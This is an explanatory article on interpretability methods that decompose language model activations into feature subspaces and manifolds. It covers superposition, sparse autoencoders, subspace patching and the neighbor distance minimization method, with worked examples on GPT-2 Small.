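# Unsupervised decomposition of language model representations into feature subspaces and manifolds

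## Activations, features, subspaces and manifolds

Unsupervised decomposition is a group of methods in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. These methods split the space of those lists into parts that each carry one kind of information, such as the day of the week or the name of the person a sentence is about, without anyone specifying these kinds in advance. Some of the methods also recover the shape that one feature's values form within its part of the space.

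### The space and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. Each layer computes an update from that vector and adds it back. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation, which is a point in d-dimensional space. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still use to test their methods, d is 768. In larger models, d is several thousand.

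The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special significance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors a model starts with. If we multiply all the embeddings by an invertible matrix and fold the inverse into the weights that read them, the model computes the same thing with different coordinates. So anyone looking for information in the residual stream has to search for directions or higher-dimensional subspaces.

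A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. On the simplest account each feature i has a direction cᵢ, and the activation is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … , with only a few of the weights aᵢ above zero.

This is the linear representation hypothesis. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with the word "Paris", whose activation might be a weighted sum of directions for France, capital cities and art, but probably not baseball. Each weight gives the strength of a feature, and changing it can change the model's behaviour. For example, increasing the weight of one direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write more about the Golden Gate Bridge.

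*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) separates two claims that are usually grouped together as the linear representation hypothesis: that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line, and that activations are sparse sums of features. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, and most methods that look for subspaces and manifolds rely on this possibility.

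*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists many features for which researchers have found a direction, including sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places. It also lists features with circular, spiral and concentric layouts, which contradict the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. They propose tying each claim to a specific model, a place in the model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Results can depend heavily on the dataset. In older work, adding and subtracting GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test ("a is to b as c is to what?") but under 30% in a larger one.

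### Superposition

If each feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, GPT-2 Small could hold at most 768 features. Superposition is the idea that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in tiny networks trained to compress several features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were usually all present stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was mostly absent, the network stored more than two.

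Features interfere with each other when their directions are not orthogonal. If five directions are spaced evenly around a plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. If features are rarely present together, these false readings seldom add up, and a threshold can filter out most of them. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) think the most important condition is mutual exclusion rather than rarity as such. For example, a token that is "Alice" cannot also be "Bob", so the two directions can overlap with little interference.

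Estimates of how many features a model can represent depend on how many may be active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives a number of features exponential in the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each one. Elhage and colleagues give a lower estimate for their toy networks because the number of active features there rises with the total. Their estimate is linear in the number of dimensions, with a multiplier that grows as features get rarer.

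Recent criticism of superposition has mostly concerned its use to explain neurons, the individual units inside a layer. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons of an early image model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a language model's neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that, across 23 open models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

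Even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes, their outputs must still overlap in the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 such neurons writing into only 768 dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other.

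### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for pulling overlapping directions apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small second network that researchers train on a large collection of activations x from one layer. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function), which gives a list z of values, one for each unit in a large dictionary. These units are the latents. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as Dz, where each column of D is the direction that one latent adds. Training minimises

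‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₀, with z = ReLU(Ex),

summed over all the activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the latents that are active, and λ sets the price of each one: raise it and the SAE uses fewer latents and rebuilds the activation less exactly. A count has no slope for training to follow, so in practice researchers put a smoother penalty in its place, or simply allow no more than k latents to be active at a time.

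This loss has no term for meaning, so people assign meanings to latents afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is active. The loss does assume a geometry in which each latent contributes one direction at one non-negative strength, as in the linear representation hypothesis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the SAE as the inverse of that hypothesis. An SAE needs several latents to represent a feature that curves through several dimensions, and there may be more than one way to divide the feature among them.

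### A feature that needs a plane

The days of the week are such a feature. Engels and colleagues found them lying in order around a circle in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, and Bhalla and colleagues plotted the same arrangement in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Real activations are noisy, but an idealised version of radius 1 is good enough to reason with:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
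| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

On the first coordinate alone, Tuesday coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Tilting the axis slightly separates the pairs, but the order becomes Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. No other tilt recovers the order of the week, because the days form a cycle and a line has two ends. A single direction can still pick out a single day, since only Monday is above 0.8 on the first coordinate. So a successful linear test for "Monday" is no evidence that the whole feature is one-dimensional.

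Representing the days requires a subspace, a flat part of activation space that passes through the origin. A few directions span the subspace, meaning that every point in it is a sum of multiples of those directions. In the example, the subspace is a plane. Projecting an activation h onto a subspace gives the part of h that lies in it. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the projection is Ph, where P = VVᵀ. Ph is the point in the subspace closest to h, and the remainder, h − Ph, is perpendicular to the subspace.

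A curved feature's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which can be smaller than the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. The circle of days has intrinsic dimension one (the angle) but lies in a two-dimensional plane. Some models represent numbers for addition roughly as a helix, which also has intrinsic dimension one but needs at least three dimensions to contain it. Colours in Llama-3.1-8B lie near a bowl-shaped surface with two coordinates, hue (which runs around the bowl) and lightness, so the intrinsic dimension is two and the containing space has three dimensions. A method that recovers the right subspace has found the space containing the feature, but not the feature's shape within it.

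A feature manifold is a low-dimensional, usually curved set of activations on which the values of one feature lie in order of similarity. Mathematicians use "manifold" more strictly, and Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". The seven days of the week, for example, give only seven points, and many different curves pass through them. There is some reason to think that the activations between such points are also meaningful, because when Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for one value of a feature to the average for the next, the model's output changed gradually too.

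### Adding manifolds together

An activation carries much more than the day. Bhalla and colleagues therefore write it as a sum of points, one from each feature manifold that is active on the input:

x = Σ mᵢ over the active features i, with each mᵢ a point on the manifold Mᵢ,

where the active manifolds are a small fraction of all there are. They call this the additive mixture of manifolds. In a sentence about a meeting on Friday, one term of the sum would be the Friday point on the circle of days, and other terms would come from whatever else the model is tracking at that word.

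The linear representation hypothesis is the special case of this model in which every manifold is a ray, the set of all points acᵢ with a ≥ 0 and cᵢ a fixed direction. A point on the ray is then mᵢ = aᵢcᵢ, and the sum becomes the earlier formula, x = Σ aᵢcᵢ. The general model also has superposition, which occurs when the sum of the dimensions of the manifolds' enclosing spaces exceeds d. Bhalla and colleagues propose the model as a setting for proofs and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

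Two directions and two weights describe any point in a plane, including the points on a circle, so Engels and colleagues still call their circles linear in the sense that they lie in a small subspace. But the two weights depend on each other. If the first coordinate of a day on a unit circle is 0.62, the second has to be 0.78 or −0.78. Engels and colleagues call a feature multidimensional, or irreducible, if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. By that standard, the circle of days is one feature, while latitude and longitude may well be two features that describe the same places.

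Moving outward along a ray makes a feature stronger, while moving around a circle changes the feature's value. Mackey and colleagues allow for both by treating an activation as a sum of rays and curved pieces, and they call this the "weak" linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues use the same phrase for a different claim, that some features are directions.

### Patching a subspace

Finding a plane in which the days form a circle leaves open whether the model uses it. The usual test starts from activation patching. Run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store an activation, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of its own. If the model now answers "Paris", the activation carried the location. This example comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, who go on to the finer version, subspace patching,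 which replaces only the part of the activation that lies in one subspace. With h the activation on the current input, h_other the activation on the other input and P the projection onto the subspace, the patched activation is

h′ = h + P(h_other − h).

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the subspace is the line along v = (0.6, 0.8), with h = (2, 1) and h_other = (1, 3). The component of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and that of h_other is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. The patch adds the difference, 1, times v to h, which gives h′ = (2.6, 1.8). The component of h′ along v is 3, the same as for h_other, and its component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −1, the same as for h.

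Huang and Hahn do the same operation on many subspaces at once. They rotate the activation so that each subspace has its own block of coordinates, replace one block with the same block from the other input, and rotate back. For the days, one would take a sentence about Monday and a sentence about Friday, swap only the block that holds the circle, and check whether the model's answers move by four days. A patch can mislead in several ways. One is that it can create an activation unlike any the model produces on ordinary text, which may be true of the vector (2.6, 1.8), since it is neither of the two activations it came from.

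### How much the labels do

An unsupervised method finds subspaces without labels, though people may use labels afterwards to interpret them. An SAE trains on activations alone, and so does the method of Huang and Hahn, which rotates the space so that activations lie close to their nearest neighbours within each block. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents by the similarity of their directions, also without labels. They then looked for circles in plots of the groups, with each point coloured by its token, and used their knowledge of the days of the week to recognise the group that represented them.

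Supervised methods need labels to guide their search. A linear probe learns a direction from examples that someone has marked as having or lacking a property. Distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues examine, uses gradient descent to find a subspace whose patching changes the output in a way the researcher has specified in advance. Some cases fall between supervised and unsupervised and are easy to misclassify. Bhalla and colleagues drew their day and colour plots with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using labels. But they ran it on sentences built from a template in which little except the day or the colour varied, so the choice of sentences served the same purpose as a label.

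The argument for working without labels is that people may choose the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black stones from white were right 62 to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Probes trained to tell "my stone" from "your stone" were right 99% of the time, so a linear representation did exist, but the earlier probes had used the wrong labels.

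### Choosing a model of the space

Unsupervised methods need no labels, but an investigator must still assume a structure for the activation space before running one. If the space divides into orthogonal subspaces, every activation has a component in each, and the subspaces' dimensions add up to d. If each activation is instead a sum of vectors from a few subspaces, there can be far more subspaces in total than could be mutually orthogonal. A local model divides the space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation, and a direction that is meaningful in one region need not be meaningful in another. A quadratic form scores a feature by xᵀQx, a weighted sum of products of pairs of coordinates, so one unit can measure, for instance, the squared length of an activation's projection onto a plane, whatever the projection's direction within that plane.

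## Dividing the whole space into orthogonal subspaces

The strictest of these models divides the whole space into orthogonal subspaces. Huang and Hahn look for such a division with neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which minimizes the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbor, measured separately in each subspace.

### Groups of features that exclude each other

NDM assumes that features come in groups whose members are mutually exclusive and can therefore share space. Features from different groups often occur together, so there is good reason for each group to have its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, with superposition only inside it. Huang and Hahn compare a group to a variable in a program and its features to the values the variable can take.

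They tested the idea on a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 12 dimensions and 40 features split into two groups of 20. On each input, a group had one active feature with probability 0.75 and none otherwise. The trained network kept the two groups orthogonal and used five dimensions for each, leaving about 6% of the variance unexplained. When each group instead had no active feature three-quarters of the time, features from different groups were rarely active together, and the groups overlapped slightly.

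### The nearest-neighbour objective

A partition consists of an orthogonal matrix R and a list of dimensions d₁, …, d_S that add up to d. The matrix rotates (and possibly reflects) each activation, ĥ = Rh, and the list cuts the coordinates of ĥ into consecutive blocks, one per subspace. For a fixed list, NDM looks for the R that minimises

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖, subject to RᵀR = I,

where ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is block s of the nth activation and n* is the activation closest to it in that block. An activation will usually have different nearest neighbours in different blocks. R cannot reduce the distances by shrinking the data, because rotations preserve length. All it can do is change which directions share a block.

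For an example in three dimensions, take three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other in the xy plane and combine each with z = +1 or z = −1. This gives six points:

(1, 0, ±1), (−0.5, 0.87, ±1) and (−0.5, −0.87, ±1).

The three vectors form one group of mutually exclusive features, and the two values of z form another. Suppose we put x and y in one block and z in the other. Projected onto the xy plane, each point coincides with the point that has the same vector and the opposite z. Projected onto the z axis, it coincides with the two other points that have the same z. Every nearest-neighbour distance is therefore 0 in both blocks.

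If x and z are grouped together and y is left by itself, every point still coincides with another on the y axis. In the xz plane, the four points with x = −0.5 coincide in pairs, but (1, 1) and (1, −1) do not coincide with any other point, and each is 1.5 away from its nearest neighbour. The objective is (1.5 + 1.5)/6 = 0.5. Grouping y and z together is even worse. All six points are distinct in that plane and each is 0.87 from its nearest neighbour, so the objective is 0.87. A block that mixes parts of different groups has more distinct combinations of values, so its points are more spread out.

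In a language model, R has to be learned by gradient descent. For each activation in a batch of 128, the program searches a larger pool of up to 409,600 activations for the nearest neighbour in every block. It then adjusts R to bring the pairs closer together, keeping the choice of neighbours fixed for that step.

### Independence and merging

Huang and Hahn also give an interpretation that does not need the groups to be perfectly exclusive. The total correlation of the blocks is

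C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out or unpredictable a variable is. C is zero when the blocks are independent. With two blocks, C is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Rotation does not change the last term, so any rotation that lowers the entropies of the separate blocks must lower C. Short distances to neighbours go with low entropy, which is why minimising them should make the blocks more independent.

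The link is loose because the usual entropy estimate averages the logarithm of the distance, while NDM averages the distance itself. Adding the logarithm did not help in preliminary experiments. In the six-point example, both wrong partitions have a total correlation of 0.92 bits, but their neighbour distances are 0.5 and 0.87. For the correct partition, both total correlation and neighbour distance are zero.

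Signal-processing researchers worked on a similar problem two decades earlier. *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (2010) describes independent subspace analysis, in which several independent sources each emit a vector and the task is to recover the sources from their mixtures. Póczos and Lőrincz (2005), in *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances*, estimated entropies for this task from distances between neighbours. Early methods required the dimensions of the sources in advance. Szabó and Lőrincz (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'*, avoided this by finding one-dimensional components and then grouping the ones that depend on each other.

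NDM finds the dimensions of its subspaces in much the same way. It starts with small blocks of equal size and trains R for a while. It then periodically estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divides it by the pair's total number of dimensions. It merges pairs that score above a threshold, starting with the most dependent, with at most one merger per eight blocks each time. After a merger, it searches for neighbours in the joint block. Training ends when no pair is above the threshold or after a maximum number of steps.

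The threshold strongly affects how many subspaces the method finds. Independence alone can't determine the number, because a single block containing the whole space has a total correlation of zero. For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn started with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions and ended up with 5 to 9 subspaces per layer at a threshold of 0.02, and 10 to 19 at 0.05. They also tried splitting large blocks instead of merging small ones, but this took longer and gave no better results.

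On the toy network with two groups, NDM started from six two-dimensional blocks. Each block came to depend on only one group, and merging then produced the correct two blocks of six dimensions. With four groups in 12 dimensions, the pairs of blocks that belonged together had normalised mutual information of 0.55 and 0.49, while every other pair was below 0.03. Larger toy networks (160 features in 32 dimensions, 400 in 64) gave partitions close to the truth but with a few mixed blocks, because R had stopped at a local minimum. All of these networks had clearly orthogonal groups, so they don't test the assumption that a model's representation space divides into orthogonal subspaces, only whether the search can find them.

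### Five tests on GPT-2 Small

Nobody has a list of the true feature groups in a language model, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which other researchers had already identified GPT-2 Small's circuit, the set of components that together produce a behaviour. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The circuits indicate where a piece of information has arrived at a token but no later component has read it yet.

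At each such place, they patched one subspace at a time with its value from an altered sentence and measured the change in the output. For example, swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause changes which name comes before "went". If the partition is good, patching one subspace should produce nearly all of the effect.

They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For effects Δ₁, …, Δ_S,

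G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

G is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and (S − 1)/S if only one has any effect, which is 0.92 for 13 subspaces. In the test with years, patching one subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 0.297. The next largest drop was 0.054, and the other eleven were all below 0.02, which gives a G of 0.72. After looking at several distributions like this one, Huang and Hahn set 0.6 as the threshold for a satisfactory result.

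A partition could get a high G by putting everything in one subspace. To guard against this, the paper also calculates G after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension, and again after dividing it by the subspace's variance. The table gives the raw, per-dimension and per-variance values, in that order. The comparison method groups SAE latents as Engels and colleagues did and turns the groups into orthogonal subspaces.

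| Information changed | Layer (from 0) | NDM | Clustered SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 |
| Position of the repeated name, at its second mention | 6 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 |
| Position of the repeated name, at the last token | 8 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 |
| The repeated name itself | 8 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 |
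| Starting year | 9 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 |

NDM averages 0.71 and the clustered latents average 0.56. The better of two versions of principal component analysis averages 0.38, and a random rotation averages 0.21. But NDM's lead over the clustered latents comes almost entirely from the two adjusted measures. On the raw effect, NDM averages 0.69 and the clustered latents 0.68, and the clustered latents do better on both tests at layer 8. NDM is better at concentrating the information in a subspace that is neither large nor high in variance.

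NDM's two weakest results are at layer 8. The name is spread over several subspaces, with a raw G of 0.50. The adjusted score of 0.38 for position at the last token is less worrying than it looks, because one 32-dimensional subspace had an effect of 2.31 there, against 0.78 for the next. Activations in the first subspace nearly all point the same way but vary greatly in length, with very long ones at end-of-text tokens. This variance probably lowers the adjusted score.

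The score of 0.71 also somewhat overstates NDM's performance, because Huang and Hahn chose its settings using these same five tests. Across the 24 combinations they tried, the average ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, with a median of 0.63. Still, 22 of the 24 beat 0.56, the best result from a search over clustering settings, so tuning does not explain NDM's lead. With the best settings, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when they collected activations from OpenWebText instead of the MiniPile dataset, even though OpenWebText is closer to GPT-2's training data. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile's greater variety helps.

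### Reading a subspace by its preimage

Huang and Hahn use preimages to find out what information a subspace contains. The preimage of an activation is the set of inputs that produce roughly the same activation. A later layer that receives only the activation cannot distinguish between these inputs, so it has access only to the information they share. Preimages are of little use in the full space, because inputs would have to match in token, position, topic and everything else, whereas within a subspace they need to match only in what that subspace encodes.

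They ran GPT-2 Small on 4,000 texts and stored about 1.2 million activations for each of four layers. For a given activation and subspace, they then retrieved the stored activations whose components in that subspace had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with the original. (Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length.)

One of their examples is the token "a" in a passage containing "under a different licence". In one subspace of layer 4, the retrieved activations all came from the token "a". In another they came from various tokens that followed "under". A third subspace returned tokens at around position 118 in their texts, and a fourth returned passages about licences and permissions. The same subspaces gave the same kinds of information for other tokens. The whole of layer 4 divides up as follows:

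| What the preimages share | Subspaces | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| The last few tokens, usually one or two | 5 | 512 |
| Repetition of a token | 1 | 64 |
| The previous token | 1 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 32 |
| Topic or main object described | 1 | 32 |
| No clear reading | 2 | 64 |

The preimages agree with the patching tests. When the previous token was changed, the subspace that seemed to hold it had an effect of 3.60, and no other subspace exceeded 0.03. The layer 9 subspace that held the starting year is used for copying more generally. On ordinary text, it held words that the model had retrieved by induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it.

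Speech models may have a similar layout. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that a single activation carries information about the previous, current and next speech sounds along nearly orthogonal directions. The study used labels to find the directions.

### Conflicting knowledge in larger models

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. No detailed circuits were available for these models, so they used prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. For example, a prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model must later complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training.

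Altering the prompt can disable either source. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented person leaves the model with nothing to recall, while replacing only the first mention leaves it with no matching statement to copy. The experimenters patched one subspace at a time, at every token, using activations from the altered prompts. They used 552 prize winners for Qwen and 719 for Gemma, after removing those the model could not recall and those whose prize name is longer than one token.

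Without patching, Qwen gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace of layer 11 from the prompts with nothing to recall raised this to 100%, while patching it from the prompts with nothing to copy left the rate of recalled answers unchanged. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected copying but not recall. Gemma also had subspaces that affected either copying or recall and had almost no effect on the other. Subspaces from random rotations or principal components usually affected both.

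Preimages suggested that the 256-dimensional subspace held little more at first-name tokens than the fact that a name had begun. Once enough tokens had appeared to identify the person, it held facts about them, such as that they were an economist. A second subspace involved in recall held the field of the most recently recognised person, even at later tokens such as "Prize".

Huang and Hahn say that the subspaces mediate the two mechanisms, not that they store the two kinds of knowledge. A subspace could matter because it carries the person's name, which the model needs to look up the answer, or because it carries a signal that the name has occurred before. One subspace may serve both mechanisms, so even a perfect partition need not separate them everywhere. Huang and Hahn also tried several merging thresholds on each model and reported the best, which makes the separation look cleaner than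 it would on a first attempt.

### Where the partition fails

The blocks are coarse, with at least 32 dimensions each in GPT-2 Small and at least 64 or 72 in the larger models. The circle of days needs only two, so even if NDM put the whole circle in one block, the block would have at least 30 other dimensions, and finding the circle among them would require another method. Huang and Hahn expect that finer partitions would reveal variables with few values, such as sentiment. NDM has so far needed modest computing time (about two hours on one H100 processor for a layer of GPT-2 Small and eight for a layer of either larger model), and longer training generally improved the scores.

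Two small subspaces in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small and four of the thirteen in layer 9 have no clear interpretation. In one of them, nearly all activations point in a similar direction, so a search by cosine similarity returns almost all of them. If that subspace carries information, much of it must be in the length of the activation, which the search ignores. The subspace with the largest effect on position at the last token, in layer 8, has the same pattern, and its preimages do not reveal what it does.

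What a subspace encodes can also depend on the input. The repetition subspace in layer 4 encodes repetition when the current token is fairly uncommon and has occurred before. Otherwise it encodes the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that the model may reuse the subspace when there is no repetition to encode, or that NDM may have failed to separate two subspaces. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) gives each region of the representation space its own directions instead of using one partition for all inputs.

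Merging subspaces by mutual information assumes that a model uses separate subspaces only for variables that are nearly independent. A city's country and continent are far from independent, so Huang and Hahn expect that NDM might merge them even if the model represents them in separate subspaces.

The assumption of orthogonality is the most serious restriction. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so it can hold at most 384 mutually orthogonal planes. If its features need more than that, no rotation can give each feature its own block. In the toy network, the four groups stayed orthogonal with 12 dimensions, but with 10 the two largest groups overlapped and the unexplained variance rose from 6.6% to 16.6%. A partition of that space could put the two overlapping groups in one block but could not separate them.

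### Why a model might use orthogonal subspaces

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found conditions in which the assumption nearly holds. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token was a single integer encoding all five outputs, with nothing to indicate that there were five. To predict the next token, a model must track the state of every process. This takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions if the model tracks all the combinations of states jointly, but only 2 × 5 = 10 if it tracks each process separately.

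Eleven dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the trained transformer's activations. The dimensions of the five processes' individual subspaces summed to 14, but together the subspaces spanned 12, so they were nearly orthogonal, with a slight overlap. Larger models with room for all 242 dimensions behaved similarly. Shai and colleagues then added noise that made tracking the processes separately less accurate than tracking them jointly. The models' activations still fell to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps and expanded only later, which suggests a bias towards separate subspaces that isn't only due to limited space.

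The main models had 120 dimensions for a task that needs 10, so the experiment does not show how a model represents more variables than it can keep orthogonal. In one variation, the processes influenced each other in a chain, so their states were correlated, but the transformer still represented them separately. NDM merges subspaces by mutual information, so it could wrongly join subspaces like these. Shai and colleagues found the subspaces by varying one process at a time, which requires knowing the processes, and they call for unsupervised tools that can find such subspaces.

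### Subspaces as parts of a circuit

A partition found by NDM and the model's weights are both the same for every input, so it should be possible to work out from the weights which subspaces each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) reads from and writes to. Linking these subspaces across layers would give a circuit that holds for all inputs. Circuits made of SAE latents don't, because the active latents change from one sentence to the next. Huang and Hahn propose subspace circuits, which they have not built, as a step towards describing a model in something like source code, with a subspace for each variable.

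In related work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) started from the weights and measured how much the subspaces used by different attention heads overlap. The subspaces that heads read from overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or slightly less, while those they write to overlapped slightly more than the read subspaces. These effects were very weak, so they are of little help in separating one variable from another.

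*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) divides the weights into components that each read or write a feature, and applies this to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2. In one induction head, a component for names and another for tokens that follow a name contributed most to the head's attention. Editing these two components removed the head's induction pattern entirely. Both are much more specific than a 64-dimensional subspace for the previous token, whatever that token is.

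*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) comes closest so far to producing source code for a model. RASP is a family of programming languages designed to describe transformers' computations. Huang et al. rewrite a trained transformer as an equivalent RASP program, then use interventions to find a small part of the program that is enough to do the task. This often produced simple, readable programs, but the transformers were small, trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, and able to handle inputs longer than those in their training data.

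## What a sparse autoencoder does to a curved feature

A sparse autoencoder does not need orthogonal subspaces, so it is not limited to 384 planes in GPT-2 Small. But several latents must together represent any feature that occupies a plane or a curved surface, and the training loss determines how they divide it.

### Rebuilding a circle

If a feature's values form a unit circle centred on the origin, two signed coordinates can reconstruct every point exactly. SAE latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs four to represent the same two coordinates, pointing along +x, −x, +y and −y. Two of the four are active at almost every point.

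The alternative is to space N latents evenly around the circle and activate only the nearest one. If a point lies at an angle φ from its latent, the best activation is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. The average over the circle is

½ − (N/4π) sin(2π/N), or about π²/(3N²) for large N.

| Latents | Active at once | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 7, evenly spaced | 1 | 6.4% |
| 14, evenly spaced | 1 | 1.7% |
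| 28, evenly spaced | 1 | 0.4% |
| 4, as two signed coordinates | 2 | 0 |

The loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent and none for inactive ones. Tiling the circle therefore gives a lower loss than using coordinates once its error falls below λ, and each further latent reduces the error without adding to the penalty. Seven latents, with one active at a time, can reconstruct the seven idealised days of the week perfectly.

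In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on a circle. The latents came to respond to separate arcs, and adding more latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In compact capture, a fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold, with no more latents than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions. The latents' activations then serve as coordinates. In the other two outcomes, each latent responds to only part of the manifold. In shattering, latents activate one after another along the manifold, much as place cells in an animal's brain fire one after another as it moves around. In dilution, several latents respond to each region, and the active set changes gradually from one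 region to the next.

| | Latents involved | Active at any one point | Activity within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About the dimension of the enclosing space | The whole group | Together |
| Shattering | Many more, increasing with the manifold's size | One or a few | Almost never together |
| Dilution | Many more | An overlapping subset | Some pairs together, others not |

All three can give a low reconstruction error, so distinguishing them requires counting the latents and checking which are active together. Bhalla and colleagues do the second check with Ising couplings, which measure direct dependence between two latents. Co-activation patterns can mislead, however. In the four-latent circle, the +x and −x latents are never active together, so the circle looks like a small case of dilution, even though it uses the fewest non-negative latents that can cover both directions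 of two axes.

### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a sparse code will use a compact group of latents if the dictionary contains one. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional flat space spanned by k latents, and let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. If μ < 1/(2k−1) and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error, then an idealised sparse decoder can reconstruct it from those k latents alone with an error of the same order.

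The bound comes from comparing a point's projections onto directions inside and outside the group of k. If the point is a weighted sum of the k directions with a largest weight of 1, its projection onto the direction with that weight is at least 1 − (k−1)μ, because each of the other directions can cancel at most μ. Its projection onto a direction outside the group is at most kμ. The first projection is larger whenever μ < 1/(2k−1). For a plane (k = 2), this condition requires all directions in the dictionary to be at least 70.5 degrees apart, counting opposite directions as the same. For a three-dimensional space (k = 3), the minimum is 78.5 degrees.

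The theorem assumes that the compact group exists and does not show that training will find it. The idealised decoder picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that part and repeats, whereas an SAE's encoder computes all the latents in one step. The theorem also covers only one manifold at a time. If four circles were active together, k would be 8 and the limit on μ would fall to 1/15.

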